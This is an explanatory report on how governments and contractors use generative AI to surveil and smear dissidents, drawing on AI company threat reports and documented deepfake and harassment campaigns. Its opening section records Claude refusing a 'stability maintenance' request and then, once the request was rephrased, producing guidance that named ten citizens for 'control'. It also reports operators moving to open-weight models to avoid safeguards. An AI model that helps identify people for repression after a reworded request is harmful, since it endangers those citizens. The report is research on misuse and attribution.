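# State use of generative AI against dissent, and the controls meant to limit it

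## What the subject covers and how it is documented

Governments, and companies working for them, use artificial intelligence to watch, discredit and silence their critics. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, lists abuses it found on its own service. In one case, a police academy student, whom Anthropic ties to a municipal cyber police unit in China, asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean blocking their petitions, summoning them for coercive talks or closely monitoring their movements and messages.

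Dissent is peaceful criticism of, or opposition to, a person's own government, voiced at home or from exile. Another operation that Anthropic found gathered information on Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army and also planned to discredit Uyghur journalists in the diaspora (Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from north-western China). Only the journalists count as dissenters, because dissent must be peaceful. A state actor is a government body, or a contractor or proxy working on its behalf.

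Transnational repression is a state's effort to silence its critics who live in other countries. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) adopts the UN human rights office's wording, which covers acts "conducted or directed by a State, or its proxy", so a government that hires a private firm still falls within the definition. Citizen Lab's *Digital Transnational Repression* lists the online tactics: spyware, phishing, surveillance, harassment, disinformation and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Citizen Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto that has investigated such attacks for two decades. In practice, repression at home and abroad overlaps. Anthropic linked the accounts in the police case to others that tracked petitioners inside China, and to a state security bureau that wanted the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march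 in Vancouver.

Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, keeps the best-known count of transnational repression. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 new incidents in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's total, have tried to silence dissidents abroad. The figures cover only "physical, direct" acts, and in 2025 most of these were detentions (49) and unlawful deportations (48). They exclude hacked phones, faked videos, dossiers written by language models, and anything a government does to critics at home. They also undercount physical acts, since Freedom House usually leaves out immigration detention that does not end in deportation. The count gives a sense of how many governments have the motive to silence critics abroad, but very little evidence of how often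 they use AI to do so.

### The technology

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can write, translate, summarise and classify it. Synthetic media are images, video, audio or documents that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media showing a real person.

A hosted model runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can see what customers do and cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, out of the maker's sight. A case in Mali involved both arrangements. A consultant who, Anthropic believes, worked with the country's state intelligence service used Claude to write the software for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models on the service's premises, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic,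 told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that other operators had also moved to open-source models once the company's safeguards caused them too much friction.

Generative AI produces something new, such as a paragraph, a picture or a cloned voice. Other AI recognises things, for example by matching a face to an identity photograph or sorting posts by topic and tone. A government that wants to silence a critic needs both kinds, because it has to find the critic before it can act. Mali's platform identifies speakers by voice when they change SIM cards, then uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

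A language model can also do both jobs alone. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it attributes to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, or to someone acting for it. The operator fed Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and got back each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. The operator also had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for people, probably invented, on both sides of Iranian politics. In March 2026 Citizen Lab gave the UN evidence that described AI as a means of both profiling people at scale and making false content about them, according to CADE's *Citizen Lab submission warns of growing digital repression targeting activists abroad*.

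In Klein's summary, AI makes state surveillance cheaper without much changing whom states target. Anthropic's most striking example is a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs. The unit once had many teams of analysts. Now a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of what outsiders know about how states use generative AI against dissent comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. These reports have an advantage over older sources because the companies can read the users' requests. For example, three Iranian propaganda operations hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but their staff told Claude where they were, which institution employed them and what their jobs were.

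But a company sees only its own service. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concedes that such activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes draws on several AI models. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic calls its own the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, so nobody can work out from them how common the practice is. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), welcome the rare operational detail but raise further doubts, which the anoni.net community sets out in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). They say Anthropic could detect only so much over a short period, and nothing it published shows that the online reconnaissance led to a physical attack. The three researchers think OpenAI, Google DeepMind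 and xAI may well be meeting similar operations, but there is no way to tell without a common reporting standard. Outsiders also see only excerpts from the logs and the company's conclusion, so they mostly have to take its word.

Leaked files sometimes help check other sources. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described S2T's products from a brochure found in files leaked from the Colombian military. Three years later Anthropic saw an operator building something very close to what the brochure advertised. The brochure also promised phishing and access to targets' devices, but Anthropic could not confirm that anyone had achieved either. Sales material shows what a firm offered, but not who bought the product or whom they used it on.

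Forensic researchers start with the infected phone or the malicious file. Citizen Lab did this after attackers sent senior members of the World Uyghur Congress tampered Uyghur-language software in March 2025. Such work can show that an attack took place and how it worked, but seldom who ordered it. Human rights researchers interview the targets. One Citizen Lab study drew on the experiences of 85 women human rights defenders from 24 countries of origin, living in 23 others. Interviews are the best evidence of what repression does to people, many of whom censor themselves or cut off contacts at home, but they are poor evidence of the tools used because a target can rarely tell whether a person or a program wrote the threat.

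Technology companies disclose so little that Harrison and Wisniak, of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, often cannot tell AI from other digital tools. They acknowledge that they mix documented cases with hypothetical ones. Their later article, *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (2026), adds that targets often take serious risks by reporting what happened to them. Its example of a deepfake is a video aimed at the US-based Uyghur campaigner Rushan Abbas, which they say "reportedly" came from the Chinese government.

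Official statements vary most in value as evidence, and a denial alone is weak evidence. Kenya's government at first denied any part in the abduction of the Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye from Nairobi in November 2024, but in May 2025 its foreign minister admitted that Kenyan law enforcement had helped Ugandan agents, according to Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan. An admission like that, made against the government's own interest, is about the strongest evidence available. Warnings from police in host countries fall somewhere in between. Belgian police told the lawmaker Darya Safai that she might be the target of a kidnapping, which is a serious warning, but the public cannot examine the intelligence behind it.

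### How firmly a case points to a state

Few of these sources establish who was responsible, and "state-linked" is a very broad term, so it helps to place each case at one of three levels.

The top step is for cases where the evidence shows that a government body did the work itself. An admission or a court finding would settle that a case belongs there, but AI cases have so far tended to rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic has "high confidence" that two units behind 16 Iranian accounts belonged with the country's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, partly because it saw them respond to tasks assigned by senior officials. This is strong evidence, but the attribution is still one company's assessment.

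On the middle step, a contractor or proxy acts for the state. The Malian consultant belongs there, as does a firm or person that Anthropic believes, with "medium confidence", produced daily briefings on dissidents for Chinese government clients. Such outsourcing may be growing. In April 2026 Citizen Lab described a Chinese shift towards state-sponsored attacks carried out by private contractors. A link through a proxy can still be strong. A US court sentenced two Russian mob leaders to 25 years in prison for a murder-for-hire plot against a journalist on behalf of the Iranian government. That case did not involve AI, but its link to a state is firmer than in most cases that do.

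The lowest step is alignment, where the content suits a government but nothing shows that the government asked for it. In Kenya, one person used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets, many praising the energy minister, and made them look like spontaneous opinion. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, and the same person ran the same routine for retail brands. An operation in Bangladesh does not reach this step because it invented news in favour of the Awami League, an opposition party that had already lost power.

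Anthropic has only "low confidence" that a contractor ran the operation against Uyghurs in Syria. The alternative it considered was that a state security organ had acted directly, so the doubt is mainly about who ran the operation, and much less about whether China was involved. The term "aligned" is also ambiguous, because Anthropic applies it to that operation and Citizen Lab applies it to attackers it discusses alongside state contractors.

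Attribution also becomes more definite as news outlets retell a story. The section on China's "cyber special operations", a harassment campaign against critics, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is based on a single ChatGPT account. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes the user as an individual "associated with" Chinese law enforcement, while CyberScoop calls the user a law enforcement official. The text of Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes the account as "linked to" law enforcement, but the headline attributes the activity to law enforcement itself.

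### The spyware trade

Spyware is software secretly installed on a phone or computer to read its contents and track its owner. Private firms sell it to governments, usually as a tool against crime and terrorism, but since the early 2010s researchers have repeatedly found it on the devices of journalists and activists. In 2012 Citizen Lab identified FinFisher, made by the Anglo-German Gamma Group, in emails sent to Bahraini activists. That year Citizen Lab also linked software from the Italian firm Hacking Team to attacks on a Moroccan news site and an Emirati human rights defender. In 2015 a hacker published Hacking Team's internal files, which showed that its customers included Sudan and Ethiopia.

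The largest scandal came in July 2021. Forbidden Stories and Amnesty International obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed clients of the Israeli firm NSO Group had identified as being of interest. NSO makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without any action by its owner. The company disputed the list, and a number's presence on it did not prove that the phone had been infected. Amnesty's technicians therefore examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37.

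Spyware is the usual comparison for AI misuse because the buyers and victims are often the same and private companies again supply the tools. Remedies have also been tried against spyware. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert (2026) told a Canadian parliamentary committee that investigations by Citizen Lab, which he directs, had helped trigger litigation and sanctions. Those measures are a natural starting point for anyone who wants to restrain repressive AI.

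Spyware and generative AI overlap less than the comparison suggests. AI is not currently a fundamental part of Pegasus, as Harrison and Wisniak point out, though it could improve such tools. Spyware has one purpose, and its seller knows which government is buying it. A language model can write both school essays and secret-police briefings, and someone working for a state may use it through an ordinary account. The consultant in Mali had a single Claude subscription. Another Iranian operator, who built malware to spy on people inside Iran, used free accounts.

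## Fake images and videos made to discredit critics

A government can make a degrading fake picture of a critic from one photograph, and most activists have published dozens, whereas spying on a critic's phone requires a flaw in the phone and, usually, a company that sells a way to exploit it. Governments smeared their opponents long before AI could generate images, so in each case it matters how much the technology added as well as who used it.

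### How a smear is put together

The target is usually someone the authorities already want to silence. Hong Kong had issued arrest warrants for the exiled politicians Carmen Lau and Ted Hui before fake sexual material about them and their families began to circulate. Attackers also harass critics' relatives. In 2024, anonymous accounts posted threats and sexual innuendo about the 16-year-old daughter of Deng Yuwen, a critic of the Chinese government who lives in the United States. Human Rights Watch (2025) says the posts were traced to China's security agencies.

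The photos and recordings needed to make a fake are easy to find. Most fake nudes are made from everyday, non-sexual photos, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized violence in the digital sphere*. Anyone who gives speeches or runs a video channel has also published samples of their voice.

From there the maker can put the target's face on another person's body, change a detail in a real picture, or generate a video in which the target appears to speak a script. Skilled photo editors could always do the first two by hand, but convincing video was much harder to make. Its spread can be seen in the output of Spamouflage, a covert network of social media accounts that promotes the Chinese government's views. Harrison and Wisniak recount that in February 2023 Graphika, a firm that studies online influence campaigns, reported that the network was using AI-generated footage of people who did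 not exist, some of it made with a British company's commercial product. By that autumn the network's videos used the face of a real critic, and a year later it was spreading sexual images of another.

Some operators post fakes in bulk on social media, while others send paper copies to a handful of people who know the target. A government with a large following can use its own account. Operators use sexual images to shame people and cut them off from neighbours, colleagues and family, and fabricated statements to damage critics' credibility. Harrison and Wisniak say faked audio could make an activist seem to confess to a crime, giving police a pretext for an arrest, but they describe this as a possibility and not as something a government has done.

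### Spamouflage in Canada

The most detailed official account of such a campaign is *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’*, by RRM Canada, a Canadian foreign ministry unit that monitors foreign manipulation online. The unit found that from 31 August 2024 the campaign targeted ten Mandarin-speaking people in Canada, with an average of 100 to 200 posts a day.

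One of the ten is a commentator who had criticised the Chinese government, and the network had already used his face in 2023. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, named him as the video blogger Liu Xin in *CCP using information operations to harass Canadian politicians*. The newer videos show his likeness accusing Canadian leaders of corruption and sexual scandals, including an affair between Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, and his foreign minister. The operators put links to the videos under posts by 65 government accounts, 20 media accounts and more than a dozen politicians. RRM Canada thinks one aim was to make the authorities investigate the commentator, as if he had made the accusations himself. It compares this to swatting, in which a harasser tricks the police into acting against someone. If so, the most important audience was the staff who run official accounts,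 who may have received hundreds of notifications a day.

A website that OpenAI had already tied to Spamouflage published the home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of the other nine. One also faced sexual deepfakes. On 16 September 2024 this person wrote on X that fake accounts had copied their name and profile picture, which made the real account harder to find. Two days later they reported that several bot-like accounts were sharing explicit fake images of them. Their birth date and passport number then appeared on the website. RRM Canada does not name this person, but The Bureau's *She Exposed Beijing's Secret Police* describes the same kind of attack on Yao Zhang, a Quebec accountant turned influencer, after she travelled to Taiwan in January 2024.

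Canada's government warned the targets, complained to the Chinese embassy and contacted the social media companies, some of which removed deepfakes. The campaign was still running in March 2025, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators* (2025). Few people saw its more than 5,000 posts, and nearly all of those on X drew at most one reaction and 30 views. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a Meta witness told Canadian parliamentarians that the network as a whole had used over 50 platforms and forums without winning substantial engagement from real communities on Meta's services.

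RRM Canada has "high confidence" that the Chinese state is responsible, but the evidence that this was Spamouflage is stronger than the evidence linking Spamouflage to the state. The evidence for Spamouflage is good and largely public. Some of the fake accounts had earlier attacked the Dalai Lama and candidates in the 2024 US elections, and the operators pasted identical text across hundreds of posts and left stray Chinese characters in it. The link to the state relies on technology companies, above all Meta, which in 2023 tied the network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement", a phrase that could cover police officers or people working for them. The case therefore belongs on one of the top two steps of the attribution scale.

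The same network is probably behind sexual deepfakes of Laura Harth, campaign director of the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, who spoke publicly about them in May 2026. Her group had documented more than 100 secret Chinese police outposts in over 50 countries, and the images multiplied as a New York prosecution that grew out of its research neared a verdict. The link between the images and the Chinese police is Safeguard Defenders' own finding, so The Bureau goes too far in writing that Western institutions do not dispute who was responsible. In February 2026 OpenAI named the group as a target of an operation run through an account tied to Chinese law enforcement. This supports the finding with evidence of motive and intent, but it does not identify who made the images.

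### Letters to the neighbours

In November 2025 Carmen Lau, a former Hong Kong district councillor who had fled four years earlier, learned that someone had sent fake sexual pictures of her to people in Maidenhead, the English town where she used to live. The Guardian's *Sexually explicit letters about exiled Hong Kong activists* (2025) reports that at least half a dozen former neighbours received letters posted from Macau, a Chinese territory near Hong Kong. The letters carried five images with Lau's face on the bodies of women who were naked or in underwear, one of them performing a sex act. They also gave her supposed measurements and her full former address, and invited the reader to visit. The local MP, Joshua Reynolds, told her about the letters, according to Needham's *Exiled Hong Kong democracy activists say they’re targeted by fake sexualised images*.

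Some of these neighbours had already received anonymous letters in March 2025 offering HK$1 million (about £96,000) for information about Lau or for taking her to the Chinese embassy. She moved house afterwards.

Ted Hui, a former Hong Kong legislator with asylum in Australia, faced a similar attack through his wife, who is not a public figure. A poster headed "Hong Kong lonely housewife" showed an old photograph of the couple above a price list for sexual services. Someone emailed it to Hui's employer and posted copies to people at and around an Adelaide address that had nothing to do with him. A man living there said the poster had frightened his wife, and that a neighbour had asked whether the house was now a brothel.

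Police in both countries opened investigations but, according to Human Rights Watch, could not trace where the images came from. Hui says the police told him the email came from an internet address in Hong Kong. Both accounts can be true, because an internet address identifies only a connection, and a user can disguise it. In December 2025 Thames Valley Police said it had made no arrests, and Lau had heard that the chance of finding the sender was slim. She had already fallen out with the force over the bounty letters, when officers asked her to sign an agreement to "cease any activity that is likely to put you at risk". For a campaigner, that could mean giving up campaigning, which is presumably what the sender wanted.

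Reynolds called the letters transnational repression "without question", but the public evidence does not put it beyond question. The Macau postmark shows only where someone posted the letters. The similarity between cases is stronger evidence, since bounty letters about Hui and two other wanted activists, Tony Chung in Britain and Kevin Yam in Australia, also reached people in those countries. This looks more like the work of one organised sender with access to addresses than of separate angry individuals. Hong Kong Watch's *United Nations must take action to protect human rights defenders* similarly describes the fakes, threats and published addresses as a documented pattern of coordinated intimidation, though the pattern does not identify who organised it.

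The Chinese embassy in London had earlier said that the bounty letters were fakes. Asked about the sexual letters, it said that pursuing "wanted fugitives" was legitimate and told the "fugitives" to surrender. Human Rights Watch concedes that not all such harassment can be traced to Beijing, but argues that official bounties and violent language in state media show the diaspora whom to treat as an enemy. That would make the state responsible for inviting the abuse even if a volunteer posted the letters. This is a serious charge, but it differs from saying that the state ordered them. On present evidence the letters stay on the lowest step. The deepfakes of the Uyghur campaigner Rushan Abbas belong there too, because the main account of them, Campaign for Uyghurs' *CFU Condemns Malicious AI Deepfake Smear Campaign* (2025), comes from the organisation she runs.

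### The White House and Nekima Levy Armstrong

The case most firmly linked to a government comes from the United States. On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP. She had helped lead a protest during a Sunday service at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is reportedly a pastor. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. About half an hour later the White House posted the same photograph on X, altered to show her crying with her face contorted, and called her a "far-left agitator". Vice President JD Vance shared the altered version (CBS News, *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*).

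The White House posted an altered picture that showed an arrested church protester in tears, and the post gave no sign that the picture was altered. By that afternoon people had viewed it about 2.5 million times, according to Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, laid the picture over another version and concluded that someone had manipulated the one the White House posted.

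The White House did not deny it. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, wrote: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokeswoman mocked people for asking. "Meme" is a poor description of this picture. Fortune (2026) notes that the administration had mostly posted cartoonish AI images, and Farid makes a similar distinction. He considered a video of President Trump dumping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet tasteless but not deceptive, whereas the tears were meant to pass as real.

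An official account posted the picture, so this case reaches the top step without any help from forensic researchers or AI companies. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that a search for earlier copies of the picture online found none. It is still unknown who made the edit and whether they used AI, though Farid thinks they probably did. There is also some dispute over whether the protest counts as dissent. The activists say it was peaceful, while the government charged them with conspiring to violate other people's rights.

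Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said the picture would prejudice potential jurors. Two defence lawyers with no stated role in the case disagreed about how much that mattered. Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that some people might assume a weeping suspect was guilty, and that he would use the post as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby expected no judge to dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful penalty over the post, and thought the real outrage was the federal prosecution. In November 2026, Hoggard (2026) reported in *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest* that journalists and dozens of others were asking the court to dismiss the wider case.

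US law gives a target like her little recourse. The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with fake intimate images, but according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*, no federal law covers altered images in general. In 2025 Trump also posted a realistic video that purported to show the FBI arresting former president Barack Obama. The source is again beyond doubt, because a sitting president published it himself. A 2025 deepfake of the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer falls outside the scale because the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee used it, and a party committee is not a government body.

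### How people recognise a fake

In Minnesota, comparison with the original image proved the alteration, but only because Noem had already published that original. NOTUS found no flaw that would give the altered version away by itself. Levy Armstrong also had her own video of the arrest, which she released the next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Few people in custody can count on having a published original or their own video.

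Automatic detection did worse. The Intercept ran the picture through SynthID, a Google system that looks for invisible markers that Google's AI tools add to their images. The first test indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture. Later tests, run at Google's request, gave inconsistent results, and one classified it as authentic. Google said that it was trying to understand the discrepancy. Even a perfect tool of this kind could recognise only images from programs that add the marker, so a picture without one might be genuine or might come from another program.

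RRM Canada judged the videos fake partly because they had distorted sound and picture and text that looked machine-translated. These flaws are good evidence, but looking for them catches careless work, and generators keep improving. The fakes that investigators find this way may well be the most poorly made ones in circulation.

Lau's case shows a different limit of detection tools. The police needed to know who had sent the pictures of her, and an image file or a sheet of paper seldom reveals that. Nobody, including the embassy, has claimed that the pictures are real, so there was no need to test them with a detector.

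### When officials call real images fake

The same uncertainty helps anyone who wants to disown genuine footage, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". If a bystander films police beating a protester, an official only has to say that AI made the video. The bystander then has to produce the original file, a second recording or a witness, and may have to reveal their identity to the same police force in doing so.

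Donald Trump used this tactic in the 2024 election campaign, when he falsely said that his opponent Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd at one of her campaign stops, and that the people in it "DIDN'T EXIST". This is only a mild example, because he held no office at the time and the photograph showed a rally, not an abuse. Trump offered no analysis of the picture, which shows how little such a claim requires. The Chinese embassy's statement that the bounty letters were fakes is closer to repression, although it did not mention AI. It is also hard to disprove, since nobody has established who wrote the letters.

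A government that publishes fakes also makes its genuine pictures easier to doubt. After the Levy Armstrong post, a White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the photographs of ICE detainees that Trump had shown reporters that week were unaltered. Farid asked why the public should now believe anything the White House posts, including its images of Venezuelan drug boats.

### What the images do to their targets

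The Canadian campaign drew few views, but views are a poor measure of this kind of abuse because it can harm its target without fooling anyone. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) draws on a growing body of research which holds that the main harm comes from making and circulating such images without consent, not from deceiving viewers. Half a dozen letters to people who know the target can therefore do more harm than thousands of unread posts.

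Lau says she was terrified and has tried to wear a cap or face mask when she goes out since the letters began. *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026) describes a 31-year-old journalist in Rio de Janeiro who wonders whether the men in a lift have seen the fake nudes of her. Nothing links a state to her case, but the fear is the same, and it would help a government that wants a critic to stay at home.

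Women are the main targets of these fakes. Harrison and Wisniak cite a 2019 study of 14,678 deepfakes, in which 96% were sexual videos, 99% of those showing women. Those figures predate today's image generators and don't measure political use. More recently, an author writing for EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, searched for legislators' names on about two dozen websites that host deepfakes and found that gender was by far the strongest predictor of who appeared. Legislators in countries with explicit laws against such images appeared less often. The author takes this as a sign that the laws deter people, though countries that pass such laws may differ in other ways.

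There is less evidence on whether the abuse silences people. Harrison and Wisniak report that 40% of women journalists who had faced digital threats or harassment stopped covering certain stories, but that figure covers all kinds of online abuse, so it cannot show the effect of deepfakes alone. Lingua Sinica's *Shamed Into Silence*, an interview with the repression researcher Marcus Michaelsen, includes a journalist's complaint that attackers target private life to destroy credibility instead of disputing the reporting. Some targets refuse to go quiet, including Harth, who said she would not give the people behind the images the satisfaction of her silence.

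Survivors also struggle to get the material taken down. UN News (2026) describes survivors who have to find every copy themselves and keep reporting them while the images spread, because platforms respond slowly and sometimes reject requests automatically. Reporting to platforms doesn't help an exile whose pictures arrived by post.

### What AI adds to older methods

Several of the most effective attacks needed little or no technology. Hui's poster used an old photograph and typed text, and forged court papers and fake obituaries discredit people without showing their faces. It is unclear whether AI was used to make the images of Lau, which she described to the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, as "AI-generated or photo-shopped".

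Mariam Al Khawaja, an exiled Bahraini human rights activist, faced false rumours that she was promiscuous and had had an abortion. The Fuller Project calls the harassment state-sponsored. If that is right, the case belongs at least on the middle step of the scale. Harrison and Wisniak retell an example that involved real images. Someone hacked the device of a Yemeni activist living in Belgium and leaked her wedding photographs, in which she wore no hijab. After the online attacks that followed, she began to censor herself and later cut back her work. No one has publicly identified the hacker, so the case cannot be placed on the scale. Uyghur campaigners abroad told Michaelsen in interviews that Chinese local authorities place video or audio calls to them from their relatives' homes in Xinjiang, a method that works because the calls are real.

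These are individual cases, not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that shaming a person depends more on knowing their circumstances than on the quality of the picture. A forger has to know which neighbours to write to, or what a family will find disgraceful. AI makes the clearest difference in the Canadian campaign. The operators needed to show a living critic saying things he had never said, in new videos month after month, and they could not have done this with an old photograph.

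## Coordinated online harassment run with language models

A single deepfake sent to the right people can hurt a critic, but other campaigns depend on volume, such as hundreds of hostile replies, dozens of copycat accounts, and thousands of complaints to a platform's moderators. These campaigns need staff, who produce paperwork. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese operation of this kind. It could see how the operation worked because someone involved had used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

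OpenAI banned the account, which it linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user regularly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics and opponents of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) at home and abroad. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compares the account to a diary, but people writing status reports have a reason to make their unit look busy and successful. As with Spamouflage, OpenAI's wording could also describe a contractor, so the case belongs on one of the top two steps of the attribution scale.

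### What the status reports claimed

In one draft the user wrote that 300 operators in their province worked on influence operations across Chinese and foreign platforms. Other drafts mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces, but OpenAI concludes only that the operations had at least hundreds of staff. According to the user, the operations ran thousands of accounts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. They had published millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones. Meta counted far fewer platforms for Spamouflage, so the foreign platform count, if accurate, probably includes many small forums and blogging sites.

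At different times the user mentioned over 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics, and sorted them by themes such as manipulating narratives, attacking a critic's legitimacy, applying psychological pressure and exploiting the platforms' own systems. Some were crude, like flooding a discussion with irrelevant posts. Others targeted a critic's family or mental health, stirred up quarrels among dissidents, or involved hacking into livestreams. Much of this matches the US Department of Justice's 2023 allegations that Chinese police officers harassed critics through fake accounts, broke into livestreams, recruited sympathetic influencers and published a dissident's private details. Prosecutors made those allegations more than two years before OpenAI's report and based them on different evidence.

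The user described uses of AI in monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documents. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which finds objects in pictures. All three are open-weight, so their makers would not have seen how the teams used them. OpenAI could not confirm the trials, though it had earlier caught users from China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

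These trials came after several of the campaigns in the status reports, which date from 2023. DeepSeek did not release R1 until January 2025. The operators, who may have been police, already had the staff, accounts and methods, and then looked for places where AI could save work.

### Choosing a target and making a plan

A campaign begins with finding out who the target is and where they are vulnerable. The status reports mention profiling without explaining how the teams did it, but an earlier case gives some idea. OpenAI banned a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to identify who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government. With a list of donors or employers, an operator would know whom else to pressure.

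The planning stage is clearest in a campaign against someone who was not a dissident at all. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who soon afterwards became prime minister. The draft plan had six parts:

1. Post and amplify negative comments about her.
2. Attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents.
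3. Stir up anger about the cost of living, using fake accounts and real Japanese internet users.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Direct public anger at US tariffs and away from China.
6. Spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that had clearly gone ahead, covering the same topics except Inner Mongolia. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* suggests that the group probably prepared the campaign with another model. That is plausible, but the planners had already supplied the six parts and may have finished the plan without help.

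The report named a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found small numbers of posts from late October 2025 on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. Many of the accounts had been created that month. In November a similar hashtag appeared in more natural Japanese, apparently because someone had noticed that the first wording was awkward. One YouTube channel used both versions with the same video.

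This match is the best evidence that the user had inside knowledge of real operations, because the hashtag was rare and new, and the user described it privately at about the time it appeared in public. One X account also links the hashtag to the harassment of dissidents. The account's only activity in January 2025 was nine replies to a post by the exiled blogger known as Teacher Li, who had quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group and called them foreign spies. The account then posted nothing until 19 November, when it posted five attacks on Takaichi with the original hashtag.

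### Posts and fake accounts

There is little public evidence that AI helped create the content, though the reports describe it doing so. None of the posts OpenAI found seemed to come from its models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons about Takaichi as AI-generated, but OpenAI does not think its tools made those either. People chose the targets, managed many of the accounts and wrote the reports that ChatGPT tidied up.

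The campaign against the dissident Jie Lijian needed little technology. The user claimed that operators had made a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone, then posted them in bulk to convince people he was dead. Voice of America's Chinese service reported in October 2023 that rumours of his death, along with mourning halls and memorial photographs, had spread on the Chinese internet that August. OpenAI also found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", created in July 2023, which published an obituary on 24 August.

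So someone did spread word of Jie's death. The match is weaker evidence of who did it than the hashtag is, because the story had been public for two years and the user could have read about it. OpenAI does not attribute the "Funeral Committee" account to any particular operation.

The same caution applies to a website where, according to the user, the teams published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The user called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the exact words in the logo of Revealscum, a site that OpenAI had publicly linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. Another report described a smear against three dissidents. One of them, Wang Dan, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, had faced accusations of sexual abuse, and the operators invented claims that tied the other two to the scandal. OpenAI found posts dating from about mid-2023 onwards on Reddit,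 YouTube, Tumblr and other sites that always named the three together, often in homophobic and pornographic language.

The user also claimed that operators had created dozens of accounts resembling that of Hui Bo, a critic on X, so that people looking for him would find the copies. When OpenAI's investigators searched X for his name, they got a page of impostors using his profile picture, and his real, verified account was not among them. Some of the impostors listed an email address and telephone number that he had not published, possibly to harass him further.

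The teams apparently also impersonated dissidents on Bluesky, a rival to X, before some of those dissidents had joined. The user said the aim was to get there before leading dissidents did. OpenAI found five accounts posing as Hui, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches imitating Teacher Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the CCP's Central Party School. An exile who joins after that has to convince followers that the real account is not another fake.

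### Turning the platforms' rules against critics

A platform with millions of users cannot have a person investigate every complaint, so it relies partly on automated systems that restrict an account after enough reports of abuse. Harassers can exploit this. The user described the method that the teams used against Hui:

1. Operators post abusive replies under his tweets.
2. He loses patience and argues back.
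3. Operators file thousands of reports against his replies for breaking X's rules.
4. X's automated systems restrict his account.

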